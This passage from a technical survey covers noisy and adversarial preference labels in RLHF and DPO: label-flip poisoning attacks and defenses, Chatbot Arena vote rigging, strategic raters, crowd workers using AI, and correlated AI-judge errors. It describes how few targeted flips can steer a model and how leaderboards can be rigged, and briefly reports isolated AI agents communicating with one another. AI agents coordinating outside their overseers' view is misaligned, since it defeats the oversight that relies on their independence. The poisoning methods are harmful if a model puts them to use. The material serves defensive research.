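Wu also trained reward models on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of preferences about conversations, after randomly swapping 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of its 160,800 training labels. The reward margin is how much higher a model scores the chosen answer than the rejected one, averaged over test pairs with unswapped labels. According to curves fitted to the results, this margin halves when 16.3% of training labels are swapped for a model with 86 million parameters, and when 32.6% are swapped for one with 2 billion.

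Ordinary accuracy, the share of test pairs on which the model prefers the chosen answer, barely changed. With 10% of labels swapped, the small model's accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points. It was still above 61% with 30% swapped, and fell to 50%, no better than a coin flip, only when half the labels were swapped.

The Bradley-Terry formula explains most of this difference. Take a pair on which 90% of raters would prefer the same answer:

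| Labels swapped at random | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of labels favoring the better answer | 90% | 82% | 74% | 66% | 50% |
| Lead that fits these labels | 2.2 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0 |

The better answer's lead halves at about 19% but doesn't disappear until 50%. A smaller margin is therefore partly a change of scale, which a company could offset by choosing a smaller τ without changing the order of the answers.

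Other measurements show damage that rescaling can't repair. With 10% of labels swapped, the small model preferred a different answer on 11% of test pairs than the model trained without swaps. Accuracy fell by only 0.9 points, so about 6% of pairs must have changed from right to wrong and 5% from wrong to right. Some of these changes may be ordinary variation between training runs, but the share of pairs that changed rose to 20% with 30% of labels swapped.

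Wu then used each reward model to pick the best of up to 64 answers to a prompt and graded the picks with the model trained on unswapped labels. The benefit of choosing from more answers shrank as the share of swapped labels grew, and disappeared at 50%. Even the model trained with half the labels swapped gave its own picks higher scores as the number of answers rose. This would happen with random scores too, because the highest of 64 random numbers is usually higher than the highest of two. A rising reward score is therefore no evidence that the answers are getting better.

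Which labels are wrong also matters. When Wu swapped the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins, the small model's preferences changed on 40% of test pairs, compared with 23% when the pairs with the largest margins were swapped. Honest raters are also most likely to make mistakes on pairs with small margins.

Real datasets contain many errors before any labels are swapped. Wu's participants agreed with the existing HH-RLHF labels only 56.1% of the time. If every pair had a right answer and both groups of raters made independent mistakes at the same rate, each group would be wrong about 33% of the time. Wu swapped labels in data that already had this noise, so the halving points aren't safe levels for a dataset's total error rate.

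### Correcting for random flips

A company can correct for random errors if it knows how common they are. Let ε here be the flip rate, the probability that a recorded label is the reverse of the right one, and not the error tolerance of earlier sections. For each pair, let *A* be the DPO penalty for the recorded label and *B* the penalty for the opposite label. The corrected penalty is

((1 − ε)*A* − ε*B*)/(1 − 2ε).

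Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan proposed a correction for wrong labels in direct preference optimization (DPO) in 2024. If each label is wrong with probability ε, the corrected penalty is (1 − ε) times the penalty for the recorded label, minus ε times the penalty for the opposite label, all divided by 1 − 2ε. Let *T* be the penalty for the right label and *F* the penalty for the wrong one. Before the division, the result is (1 − ε)*T* − ε*F* if the recorded label is right and (1 − ε)*F* − ε*T* if it is wrong. When these are averaged according to their probabilities, 1 − ε and ε, the *F* terms cancel and leave (1 − 2ε)*T*. Dividing by 1 − 2ε gives *T*, so on average the model trains as if every label were right.

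The division also magnifies random variation, so the company needs roughly 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many labels:

| Flip rate ε | 10% | 30% | 45% | 50% | 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divisor 1 − 2ε | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0 | −0.4 |
| Labels needed, compared with error-free ones | 1.6 times | 6 times | 100 times | no number is enough | 6 times |

At a flip rate of 50%, the labels are random and the formula divides by zero. Above 50%, the divisor is negative, which reverses the labels. Correcting for a flip rate of 70% is therefore the same as reversing every label and correcting for 30%.

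The company must know whether the true rate is above or below one half. It can't learn this from the labels, because of the same mirror-image problem as in Dawid-Skene estimation. If the company assumes 30% and the true rate is 70%, the *T* terms cancel instead, and the model learns exactly the wrong preferences.

A company can estimate how often its preference labels are flipped by collecting trusted labels for a random sample of pairs. If it labels 400 pairs itself, the share that disagrees with the recorded labels will usually be within five percentage points of the true flip rate. But correcting for the average rate is enough only when the flips are random. Suppose colluders flip every label on one political topic that makes up 5% of the pairs, and all other labels are right. The company measures a flip rate of 5% and corrects for it, but the true rate on that topic is 100%, so the model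 still learns the colluders' answers.

### How many labels an attacker must flip

Attackers who choose which labels to flip can succeed with far fewer than half of them. Kusaka and colleagues study a rater who can give false labels but can't change the prompts or answers. Their reward model scores an answer by adding up weighted features. In practice, the features are thousands of numbers that a language model computes from the text, but we can imagine them as qualities like length or politeness.

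Each label adds to or subtracts from a total for every feature, and these totals determine the trained model. If there are many more pairs than features, many different sets of flipped labels produce the same totals. An attacker can start with any set that produces the model they want and use linear programming, a standard optimization method, to look for one with fewer flips.

Kusaka and colleagues started with an existing attack that flips 5% of the labels to make a model's answers longer. On HH-RLHF, the attack flips about 8,000 labels, and it made three models' answers 55% to 163% longer on average. Their method used 20–30% fewer flips and still made the answers 27% to 127% longer. It reduced flips by only 8–13% on a dataset with 73,907 pairs, and not at all on one with 3,820 pairs, which has fewer pairs than features. A bigger dataset isn't automatically safer, because it gives the attacker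 more ways to reach the same result.

The attacker in this work can see every label and flip any of them, whereas a real rater can flip only the labels on the pairs the company assigned. If the company assigns pairs at random, a group that makes up 5% of the raters controls about 5% of the labels, but probably not the ones most useful to an attacker.

Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, calculate a minimum number of flips for DPO. They assume a log-linear model, in which training changes only the weights on a fixed set of features. Every label pulls on these weights, and each flip changes the total pull by a fixed amount, however far training has gone. This is because flipping a label always changes the penalty by exactly the chosen answer's lead, and in a log-linear model the lead changes at a constant rate as the weights change. In the earlier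 example, the lead was 2, and the flip raised the penalty from 0.13 to 2.13.

With honest labels, training ends at weights where the labels' pulls cancel out. At the weights the attacker wants, honest labels leave a net pull of size *G*, which the flips have to cancel. Each flip changes the pull by at most 2τ, so the attacker needs at least *G*/(2τ) flips. If *G* is 100 and τ is 0.1, the attacker needs at least 500 flips.

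The minimum number of flips is higher if their effects point in different directions. A hundred flips have 100 times the effect of one if they all point the same way, but only ten times the effect if they are at right angles to each other. Yang and colleagues use this to prove that a given number of flips cannot reach a particular target. Their formula depends on the two most similar pairs in the dataset, so a single near-duplicate can weaken the guarantee considerably.

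The experiments flipped the labels on 7 of 50 pairs, or 10 of 401, and an algorithm given the attacker's target could identify the flipped labels. Choosing which labels to flip can therefore be easy when a small attack exists, but the experiments didn't measure how many flips it would take to give a large language model a particular harmful behavior.

### Removing the labels that could do the most harm

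In October 2026, the same researchers published a defense in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026). The method calculates how much damage each label could do if it were false, then drops the *K* most dangerous pairs, where *K* is an upper limit on the number of flipped labels. It doesn't need to identify which labels are false. A pair is dangerous if its two answers have very different features. Flipping the label doesn't change the size of this difference, so attackers can't use their labels to hide a pair from the filter. Another version keeps the dangerous pairs but gives them less weight.

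The tests used 160,000 training pairs from Stanford Human Preferences, with 48,000 labels (30%) flipped. The researchers measured the distance between the resulting model and one trained on the original labels. When the attacker had flipped the most dangerous pairs, removing them reduced this distance from 0.155 to 0.018, and the softer version reduced it to 0.064. The gains were much smaller against an attack aimed at a particular target. With an extra penalty to keep the model near its starting point, ordinary DPO had a distance of 0.130, and adding removal reduced it only to 0.118.

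An attacker who expects the filter can avoid flipping the most dangerous pairs. After the company drops 48,000 pairs, all 48,000 flips could be among the 112,000 that remain, which would raise the share of false labels from 30% to 43%. If the attacker can flip half the labels, every remaining label could be false, so this defense also can't protect a company whose reliable labels are a minority.

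Removal also discards honest labels, many of them on the pairs with the clearest differences. Yang and colleagues found that when attacks were smaller, losing these labels and adding the extra penalty could do more harm than the attack itself. The guarantee doesn't hold if *K* is set too low, but setting it too high wastes data. The theory covers only log-linear models, although the researchers have begun testing small models of other types.

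### Vote rigging on Chatbot Arena

Attackers have more freedom when anyone can vote. On the website Chatbot Arena, a visitor enters a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site then reveals the names and ranks the models with the Bradley-Terry formula. These votes are the same kind of label used to train models, although here they are used to compare models instead.

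*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) shows that hiding the models' names offers little protection. For most of the models tested, a simple program that counted words could detect with over 95% accuracy whether the model had written an answer to a well-chosen prompt. An attacker can use such a program to vote for a favored model whenever it appears.

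In simulations based on the site's real voting records, 696 false votes were enough to move the second-ranked model to first place. That is about 0.04% of the roughly 1.7 million votes in the dataset. Moving the third-, fourth- and fifth-ranked models up one place each took fewer than 1,000 votes in two cases and 1,236 in the other. But the attacker can vote only when the model they are promoting comes up, so casting the 696 votes required going through about 45,000 comparisons.

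*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) describes a way around this. The Bradley-Terry formula fits all the scores together, so a vote between two other models can also help the attacker's favorite. Suppose the favorite has often beaten model B. If the attacker votes for B against model C, B's score rises, and the favorite's wins over B count for more. An attacker who can identify every model can therefore use nearly every comparison. In simulations, hundreds of comparisons were enough to raise models' ranks this way. One small model rose 15 places, while about 27,000 ordinary votes raised it by one.

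Min and colleagues count every comparison as a vote, so their hundreds of votes should be measured against the other paper's 45,000 comparisons, not its 696 votes.

By January 2025, Chatbot Arena had bot protection, limits on how fast users could vote, and checks for malicious users. It also discarded votes if an answer revealed a model's name. It was adding logins and reCAPTCHA. Its operators knew of no attempts to rig the ranking.

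Such defenses work mainly by making attacks more expensive. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* estimates that an attack costs about $440 without any defenses, almost all of it for building the program that recognizes the model. If the site ignored repeated prompts, the attacker would need a new prompt and a newly trained program each time, at about $2.20 per comparison, so the 45,000 comparisons would cost $99,000. At the same rate, 500 comparisons would cost only $1,100, although recognizing every model is harder than recognizing one.

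The site can also look for users whose votes differ from the usual pattern. Attackers can avoid detection by voting in line with the public ranking whenever the model they favor isn't in the comparison. One proposed defense is to publish slightly altered scores. Attackers who copy the ranking then reproduce its deliberate errors, which distinguishes them from honest visitors, who vote on the answers they read. Larger alterations make attackers easier to catch but the ranking less useful.

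### Raters who want to influence the result

A rater doesn't need to be malicious to give false labels. Someone who cares about how a model behaves may exaggerate to get their way, as voters sometimes do in elections. A training method is strategyproof if no rater can get a result they like better by misreporting their preferences.

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that two existing methods for combining different people's preferences aren't strategyproof. With one of them, a single strategic rater can make the result almost worthless in the worst case. This rater disagrees with everyone else and pretends to care intensely about a feature that matters to nobody, which gives their labels far too much influence.

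With *k* raters, any method that prevents all such manipulation (a "strategyproof" method) can end up with only 1/*k* of the best possible average satisfaction. The proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem from voting theory. Roughly, under that theorem, a strategyproof voting rule must either always follow one particular voter or choose between only two fixed options. With 100 raters, following one person could please that person and nobody else.

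Their compromise estimates each rater's preferences separately, then takes the median weight for each feature. Suppose five raters want a feature to have weights of 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6. If the rater who wants 6 claims to want 100, the average jumps from 4 to 22.8, but the median stays at 4. Using the median removes most of the incentive to exaggerate, provided the model can adjust each feature without affecting the others.

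The method needs a lot of data from each rater. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound on the loss is √(*d*/*k*) + *k*√(*d*/*n*) for *d* features, *k* raters and *n* labels per rater. With ten features and 1,000 raters, the first term is 0.1, and getting the second term down to 0.1 would take a billion labels per rater. The method may do much better in practice than this worst-case bound. A median also protects against exaggeration only when most raters are honest, because a colluding majority can move it to any value.

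### Sabotage or different values

All these defenses treat unusual labels as a threat, although many come from people who simply disagree. Wu cites research that found preferences diverged in over 30% of examples, for systematic reasons and not just because of random noise.

Training can suppress a minority's preference even when no raters are removed. Suppose 60% of raters prefer blunt medical advice and 40% prefer cautious advice. The Bradley-Terry formula then scores the blunt answer higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4. If the language model was equally likely to give either answer before training, and the KL penalty weight τ is 0.1, the ideal trained model gives the blunt answer about 58 times as often as the cautious one.

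One response to disagreement among raters is to keep it in the data and train models that can serve different groups. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that companies should first check whether each label reflects a real preference. People often answer questions they have no opinion about, make up a preference on the spot, or understand a word like "helpful" differently. Ghafouri and colleagues propose repeating or rewording questions and giving less weight to raters whose answers vary without a good reason.

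Filtering out the most inconsistent raters would remove some meaningless labels, but it can also change the result. When Ghafouri and colleagues tested this on two datasets, the majority's verdict on whether content was harmful reversed for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings shifted by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. They take this as evidence that inconsistency is biased in one direction and distorts the data. But if the inconsistent raters also differ from the others in their values, the filter removes some of those values too.

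Consistent labels don't show that a rater is honest. A saboteur who always picks the more harmful answer is consistent, and so is a person with unusual but sincere views. If both consistently disagree with the majority, TriTrust-PBRL reverses both raters' labels.

Trusted labels don't remove this problem, because someone has to choose the trusted raters. In the medical example, Meister and Valiant's method, working as intended, will recover the cautious group's preferences if a company takes its trusted labels from doctors who favor caution, and the other group's if it takes them from patients who favor bluntness.

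A company can separate some saboteurs from dissenters by adding questions with checkable answers, such as whether a piece of code runs. People who lie about everything will fail these, while honest dissenters should do as well as anyone else. But a saboteur who lies only about values will pass, and that person's labels on the value questions can be identical to an honest dissenter's.

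## When the raters are AI systems

Many labels now come from language models. Some data collectors openly have a model judge which of two answers is better, because a model's label costs far less than a person's. Others pay people for labels, and some of those people paste the task into a chatbot and submit its answer. Either way, labels that seem to come from hundreds of separate raters may come from one model and repeat its mistakes.

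### How often crowd workers use AI

Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reports that several contractors hired to improve OpenAI's models were fired for covertly having AI do the work.

Estimates of how many crowd workers use AI vary greatly. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) cites a 2023 estimate by Veselovsky and colleagues that 33–46% of workers on Mechanical Turk (MTurk) used a language model to summarize texts. Because summarizing is easy to hand to a chatbot, Xu and Malkin tried an ordinary five-minute survey about drones and privacy. They flagged workers who admitted using AI or whose copying and pasting suggested it.

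In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) looked for AI agents that complete whole surveys on their own. One of their tests hides an instruction in transparent text, which people don't see but agents read. They kept the five tests that best separated AI agents from 211 people who took the survey in person.

In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 weekly users with those users' work records on Prolific, rather than relying on such signs.

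| | Period | Sample | Share with signs of AI use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and Malkin | July–August 2025 | 50 Prolific workers | 8% |
| Xu and Malkin | July–August 2025 | 49 MTurk workers | 84% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Published October 2026 | 200 Prolific workers | 6% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Published October 2026 | 100 MTurk workers | 41% |
| Sehgal and colleagues | December 2022–February 2026 | 712,930 Prolific submissions | 1% |

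The choice of platform matters. The 6% failure rate on Prolific is not far above the 2.4% rate among people who took the same tests in person. On MTurk, 41% of Xu and Malkin's participants had closely related internet addresses, so a few people may have been running many accounts.

The 1% is a share of submissions, not workers. About 68% of the workers had used ChatGPT on a study at least once, but 5% of them made 64% of the assisted submissions. The true rate could be higher, because most of these workers also used other AI services, whose records the researchers didn't have. It could be lower for Prolific as a whole, since the study covered only weekly ChatGPT users.

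Workers have little reason to stop using AI, since Sehgal and colleagues found that researchers approved 99.6% of AI-assisted submissions. About half of these submissions involved choices, ratings or exact answers, which Prolific's AI detector doesn't screen. Blocking copy and paste doesn't reliably prevent AI use either. When Xu and Malkin tried it on MTurk, they estimated that at least 27.5% of workers still used AI, and 29% gave useless answers, such as "yes" to a question that asked for an explanation.

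Workers who use AI for written answers may not use it for labels. In Xu and Malkin's survey, 67% of the flagged workers passed a multiple-choice reading check, compared with 91% of the others. All three chatbots the researchers tried answered it correctly. The researchers suspect that some of the flagged workers pasted in text for the open questions and clicked through the rest. Random clicks lower the reliable fraction α, but they do less damage than copied answers because they don't agree with one another.

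Labels also give a detector much less information than text does. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, propose a score that uses the collector's own sample of AI labels. Roughly, it measures how well workers' answers predict each other once the AI's answer is known. Among items that the model labels yes, workers who copied it all answer yes, so their answers add no information. Workers who looked at the items will reject some of the same ones, which raises their scores. But if workers copy a model that the collector hasn't sampled, the mistakes they share could pass for human agreement.

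A determined attacker can evade detection. An expert who knew all of the tests in the seven-platform study built an agent that the tests never caught. The agent cost $6.23 per survey, while participants earned $1, so running it for the pay would lose money. Someone who wanted to change the results might consider that a low price for each fake rater.

### Different models, same mistakes

Xu and Malkin's survey also asked, "If you could have dinner with anyone, who would it be?" Of the 46 workers they suspected of using AI, 16 named a scientist, and six of those chose Alan Turing. Only one of the other 153 workers named a scientist.

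Using several different models helps less than one might expect, because they often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards, one with 71 models and the other with 349. On the first, where every question has three wrong answers, two models that both got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. On the second, where most questions have nine wrong answers, the figures were 42% and 13%.

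Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Two models with no publicly stated connection, one from Google and one from the company Writer, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measures how much more often two models agree than their accuracy alone would predict. Its score is 0 for models that err independently and 1 for models that always agree. Among 130 models, more capable models made more similar mistakes, even when the researchers compared only models from different developers. The models in both studies are now at least a year and a half old, so the exact rates may have changed.

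Shared mistakes also distort the grades that AI judges give. A judge marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have made the same mistake. In one of Goel and colleagues' examples, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On a multiple-choice version of the test, the Llama model got 51% correct and Qwen2.5-7B got 41%.

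### Twenty raters can be worth two

Suppose a collector averages the ratings of *n* raters. Each rater's error has variance *s*², and the errors of any two raters have correlation ρ. The variance of the average is then

(*s*²/*n*) × (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ).

The first factor is the variance for independent raters. The second accounts for each rater's overlap with the other *n* − 1. Since *m* independent raters would give a variance of *s*²/*m*, the correlated group is worth

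*m* = *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent raters.

With ρ = 0.5, 20 raters are worth 20/10.5, or about 1.9.

| Correlation ρ | 5 raters | 20 raters | 1,000 raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 20 | 1,000 |
| 0.05 | 4.2 | 10.3 | 19.6 |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 4.2 | 5.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.0 |

If raters' errors have a pairwise correlation of ρ, a group of any size is no more informative than 1/ρ independent raters. Even a correlation of 0.05 limits the group to the equivalent of 20.

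For yes-or-no labels, ρ depends on how often two raters are wrong about the same item. If each is wrong on 10% of items, both are wrong on 1% when their errors are independent and on 5.5% when ρ = 0.5. Kim and colleagues' 60% covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it is not a value of ρ. Goel and colleagues' score equals ρ for two equally accurate raters who give plain yes-or-no labels, but their tests used multiple-choice questions. A collector therefore has to measure ρ on their own task, which requires some trusted labels.

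Correlation also makes unanimous votes misleading. Suppose 21 AI judges are each wrong on 10% of items. On a random half of the items they all give the same answer, and on the other half they err independently, so ρ is 0.5. Their majority vote is wrong on about 5% of items, and adding more such judges won't lower that rate. If all their errors were independent, the vote would be wrong on fewer than one item in 500,000. The judges are unanimous on about 55% of items, and 9% of those unanimous answers are wrong, which is only slightly better than a single judge's 10% error rate.

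### Guarantees that need independent errors

Dawid-Skene estimation treats shared mistakes as evidence of accuracy. Suppose three of five raters are copies of one model that is right on 80% of items, and the other two are people who are each right on 90% and err independently. The three copies always win the majority vote, so the algorithm estimates their accuracy at the highest value it allows, say 95%, and the people's at only 74%. When both people disagree with the model, they are right 95% of the time, but the algorithm gives the model's answer a 99.9% probability of being correct.

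Unlike the impostors described earlier, copies of one model can form the largest agreeing group without any plan to deceive the collector. Separate instances may also coordinate. In August 2026, the evaluator METR reported that supposedly isolated AI agents had communicated with one another.

The theorems of Steinhardt and colleagues and of Meister and Valiant let unreliable raters behave in any way, so they can still apply if the collector counts copies of one model as adversaries and enough independent reliable raters remain. They don't apply if the copies are supposed to be the reliable raters. In a crowd of 10,000 with α = 0.2, all 2,000 reliable raters could be copies of one accurate model. Their mistakes would then never cancel out, so the collector would in effect have one reliable rater.

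Awasthi and colleagues' procedure uses a trusted label only when a vote is close. If nearly all the raters, including the reliable ones, make the same mistake, the vote is lopsided, so the procedure accepts the wrong answer without checking it against a trusted label.

### Correcting an average with a random sample

Researchers can measure a model's mistakes with a random sample of trusted labels, but not by adding more copies of the model. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses such a sample to correct an average of machine labels. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the version for yes-or-no labels.

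Let θ be the share of items whose true label is yes, and let *p* be the share that the AI judge labels yes. Then

θ = *p* − (*p* − θ).

The collector can estimate *p* very precisely, because machine labels are cheap. The bracket is the judge's bias, or the average difference between its labels and the true ones. The collector estimates this bias from a random sample of items that have both kinds of label:

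estimate of θ = judge's average on all items − (judge's average on the sample − trusted average on the sample).

A random sample gives an estimate of the judge's bias that is correct on average, whatever mistakes the judge makes. The method therefore doesn't require judges' errors to be independent. If 21 judges with correlated errors vote, the collector can treat their majority vote as a single judge and measure its bias directly.

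As a realistic error rate, *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 agreed with people's preferences on 68% of comparisons. Suppose a company wants to know how often people prefer model A's answers to model B's. An AI judge labels 100,000 comparisons and prefers A in 61% of them. People then label a random 500:

| | Judge prefers A | Judge prefers B | Total |
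|---|---|---|---|
| People prefer A | 200 | 50 | 250 |
| People prefer B | 110 | 140 | 250 |
| Total | 310 | 190 | 500 |

In the sample, the judge prefers A 62% of the time and people prefer it 50% of the time, a bias of 12 points toward A. The corrected estimate is 61 − 12 = 49%, so A's apparent lead disappears.

The correction has its own sampling error. If *d* is the share of items on which the judge and people disagree, *n* the number of machine labels and *m* the size of the trusted sample, the variance is

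*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (*d* − (*p* − θ)²)/*m*.

Here *d* is 32%, and the 95% margin of error is 4.8 points. The 500 human labels alone would give 50% with a margin of 4.4 points, so the company would get a slightly more precise estimate by ignoring the judge.

*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) describes a remedy that multiplies the judge's labels by a weight λ wherever they appear in the formula. The estimate stays unbiased for any fixed λ, and a good choice of λ makes it at least as precise as an estimate from the human labels alone. The table shows the margins of error for 500 human labels. The second row assumes the judge errs equally often in each direction.

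| Judge agrees with people | Human labels alone | λ = 1 | Best λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 68% of the time | 4.4 points | 4.8 points | 4.1 points |
| 90% of the time | 4.4 points | 2.8 points | 2.6 points |

With the weaker judge, the best λ is 0.38, and the 500 human labels become as useful as about 580. The stronger judge makes them as useful as about 1,400.

### How the trusted sample can go wrong

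The collector should not choose the sample by picking items that seem likely to be wrong. In the example with 21 judges, the shared mistakes are all on items where the vote is unanimous, so a collector who checked only disputed items would find none of them. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most work applying these methods to AI evaluation assumes that earlier answers don't influence which items people label. Some newer versions allow that influence but have to correct for it.

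The people who supply trusted labels also shouldn't see the judge's answers before giving their own. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports an experiment with 410 annotators on subjective labeling tasks. Those who saw AI suggestions largely adopted them, which significantly changed the distribution of labels, and they worked no faster. If the people in the example above had accepted half of the judge's mistakes in each direction, the measured bias would have been 6 points instead of 12, and the company would have reported 55% for A.

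### A correct average with wrong labels

Prediction-powered inference corrects the average but doesn't change the individual labels. In the example, the judge disagrees with people on about 32,000 of the 100,000 comparisons. The company can identify the 160 of these that are in the sample. It knows roughly how many other labels are wrong, but not which ones.

An average can be exactly right even when many labels are wrong. If the judge wrongly chose A on 16% of comparisons and wrongly chose B on another 16%, its bias would be zero, but 32% of its labels would be wrong.

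The method therefore suits a company that wants to compare two models, but not one that needs a clean training set. For individual labels, a collector can use the method of Candès and colleagues, which sends uncertain items to an expert but requires far more expert work. Each average also needs its own sample, so a company that wants the same precision on each of 20 topics needs about 500 human labels per topic.

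### Preferences cannot replace all true labels

Dong, Hou and colleagues (2026) prove in *Labels or Preferences?* that comparisons alone are generally not enough to correct AI labels, though people often find it easier to compare two answers than to supply the right one. In their model, two AI systems each guess the true value for an item. A person can either say which guess is closer or, at a higher price, supply the true value.

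Suppose the guesses for a message's politeness are 14 and 18 on a scale from 1 to 25, and the person says 18 is closer. The true score could be 17 or 25. If every message is like this, the comparisons fit an average of 17 as well as an average of 25, however many the collector buys. Dong and colleagues prove that if true labels contain information that preferences lack, the variance of the best estimate grows without limit as the share of items with true labels approaches zero.

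Some preferences are still worth buying alongside true labels if the ratio of a true label's price to a preference's is higher than the ratio of their information values. For example, the best mix includes preferences if a true label costs ten times as much as a preference but is only four times as informative.

Dong and colleagues tested their method on 5,512 online requests that people had scored for politeness. Combining true scores with preferences gave more precise estimates than spending the whole budget on true scores. However, they computed the preferences from the human scores, so the test leaves out the mistakes people make when they compare answers.

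When two AI systems disagree on a yes-or-no label, a comparison showing which guess is closer to the truth is as good as the true label, because one of the guesses must be right. When they agree, the comparison provides no information, so it can't detect mistakes that both systems make.

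## A worked plan for collecting labels from a mostly untrusted pool

Suppose a company has 100,000 pairs of answers written by a language model and wants to know which answer in each pair is better. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume every pair has one correct preference. The company recruits 500 people online. It doesn't know that only 30% of them are reliable, meaning they pick the better answer 75% of the time and make independent errors. The other 70% collude.

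### What a vote would produce

If the colluders always pick the worse answer, only 0.3 × 0.75 = 22.5% of the votes are correct. A majority of five votes is then right on about 8% of pairs, and adding more votes lowers that percentage toward zero.

As with the inverted labels in the Dawid-Skene example, a few trusted labels would expose this attack, and the company could then reverse the vote. With ten votes per pair, the reversed vote is right on about 97% of pairs.

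Reversing the majority vote would not work against smarter colluders. If each of them randomly picks the correct answer 39% of the time, that answer gets half of all votes. They could also act as impostors, and 350 colluders are enough to form two groups, each as large as the reliable one.

### Assigning the pairs

The company assigns pairs at random so that colluders can't concentrate on the ones they want to influence. Each rater labels 2,000 pairs, for a total of a million labels, or ten per pair. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), trained annotators took between ten seconds and five minutes to label each preference pair. At a minute each, 2,000 pairs would take about 33 hours.

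Each rater has to label this many pairs so that raters overlap. Two raters who each label 2,000 random pairs share 40 on average, but with 200 each they would share 0.4. Two reliable raters agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5% of the time, or on 25 of 40 shared pairs. A reliable rater and an impostor with unrelated labels agree on about 20.

For any two raters, five extra agreements could easily be luck. But each reliable rater shares about 6,000 judgments with the other 149, enough to easily tell a 62.5% agreement rate from 50%. The company can therefore put all the agreement rates in a 500-by-500 table and use a standard clustering program to sort the raters into groups.

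No theorem in the earlier sections guarantees that this will work with so few raters. Meister and Valiant's method would have to compare answers on groups of three pairs and would need on the order of 10¹⁵ raters. The company also can't follow Awasthi and colleagues in dismissing everyone who misses a trusted label, because a reliable rater here gets one pair in four wrong. And colluders who expect clustering may imitate the reliable raters well enough to join their group. The company should treat the groups only as a source of candidate labelings.

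### Choosing among five candidates

Suppose the program finds three groups. The majority vote within each group gives one candidate labeling. The company adds the majority vote of the whole crowd and, in case the colluders simply lie, the reverse of that vote, for a total of five candidates.

On an average pair, three of the ten labels come from reliable raters. Even if the program identifies those raters exactly, their vote is right on about 81% of pairs. If they all get the same hard pairs wrong, or all consult the same chatbot, the figure will be closer to 75%.

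After the crowd has finished, the company draws pairs at random and has trusted raters label them without seeing the candidates. Even the best candidate would probably fail the 13-label elimination described at the start, so the company keeps the candidate that agrees with the largest number of trusted labels.

Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, shows how many labels this takes. If the company checks *k* random pairs, the chance that a candidate's measured accuracy is off by more than *t* is at most 2e^(−2*kt*²). The rest takes three steps:

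1. For five candidates, the chance that any measurement is off by more than *t* is at most 10e^(−2*kt*²).
2. Setting this to 5% gives *k* = ln(200)/(2*t*²).
3. With *t* = 0.05, *k* is 5.3/0.005, or about 1,060.

If every measurement is within five percentage points of the true accuracy, the winner may look up to five points better than it is, and the best candidate up to five points worse. So with 95% confidence, the winner's accuracy is within 10 points of the best candidate's.

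This does not show how good the best candidate is, but the company can measure that with the same 1,060 labels. If the winner matches only 55% of them, the company knows that the collection has failed.

The number of trusted labels needed depends heavily on how close the candidates are in accuracy. If the reliable group's labeling is right on 81% of pairs and the other four are right on about half, about 90 trusted labels are enough to pick the reliable group's. Getting within five percentage points of the best candidate in every case takes about 4,200 trusted labels. Getting within one point takes 106,000 by this formula, which is more than the whole collection.

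### Mistakes by the trusted raters

Trusted raters make mistakes too. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (Hartmann, 2026), two people with expertise in linguistics sorted uses of "they" into three categories. Their agreement was 0.83, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. If the categories were equally common and the two made independent mistakes at the same rate, each was wrong about 6% of the time, even with the truly ambiguous cases left out.

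Random mistakes at a rate *e* don't change which candidate is best, but, as with flipped preference labels, they multiply the number of labels the company needs by 1/(1 − 2*e*)². At 6% that is about 1,370 labels instead of 1,060, and at 10% about 1,660.

Mistakes that favor one candidate are worse, because a larger sample doesn't remove them. If one of five trusted raters secretly works for the colluders, that rater can make the colluders' candidate look up to 20 points better than it is. Having two people label the same pairs independently would expose a rater who disagrees with colleagues unusually often, but not a misconception that all the trusted raters share.

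### An unknown reliable fraction

The company doesn't know that α is 30%, and a clustering program usually needs a rough group size as input. The company can run the program four times, assuming reliable fractions of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, and keep five candidates from each run. Choosing among 20 candidates takes about 1,340 trusted labels, only 280 more than choosing among five.

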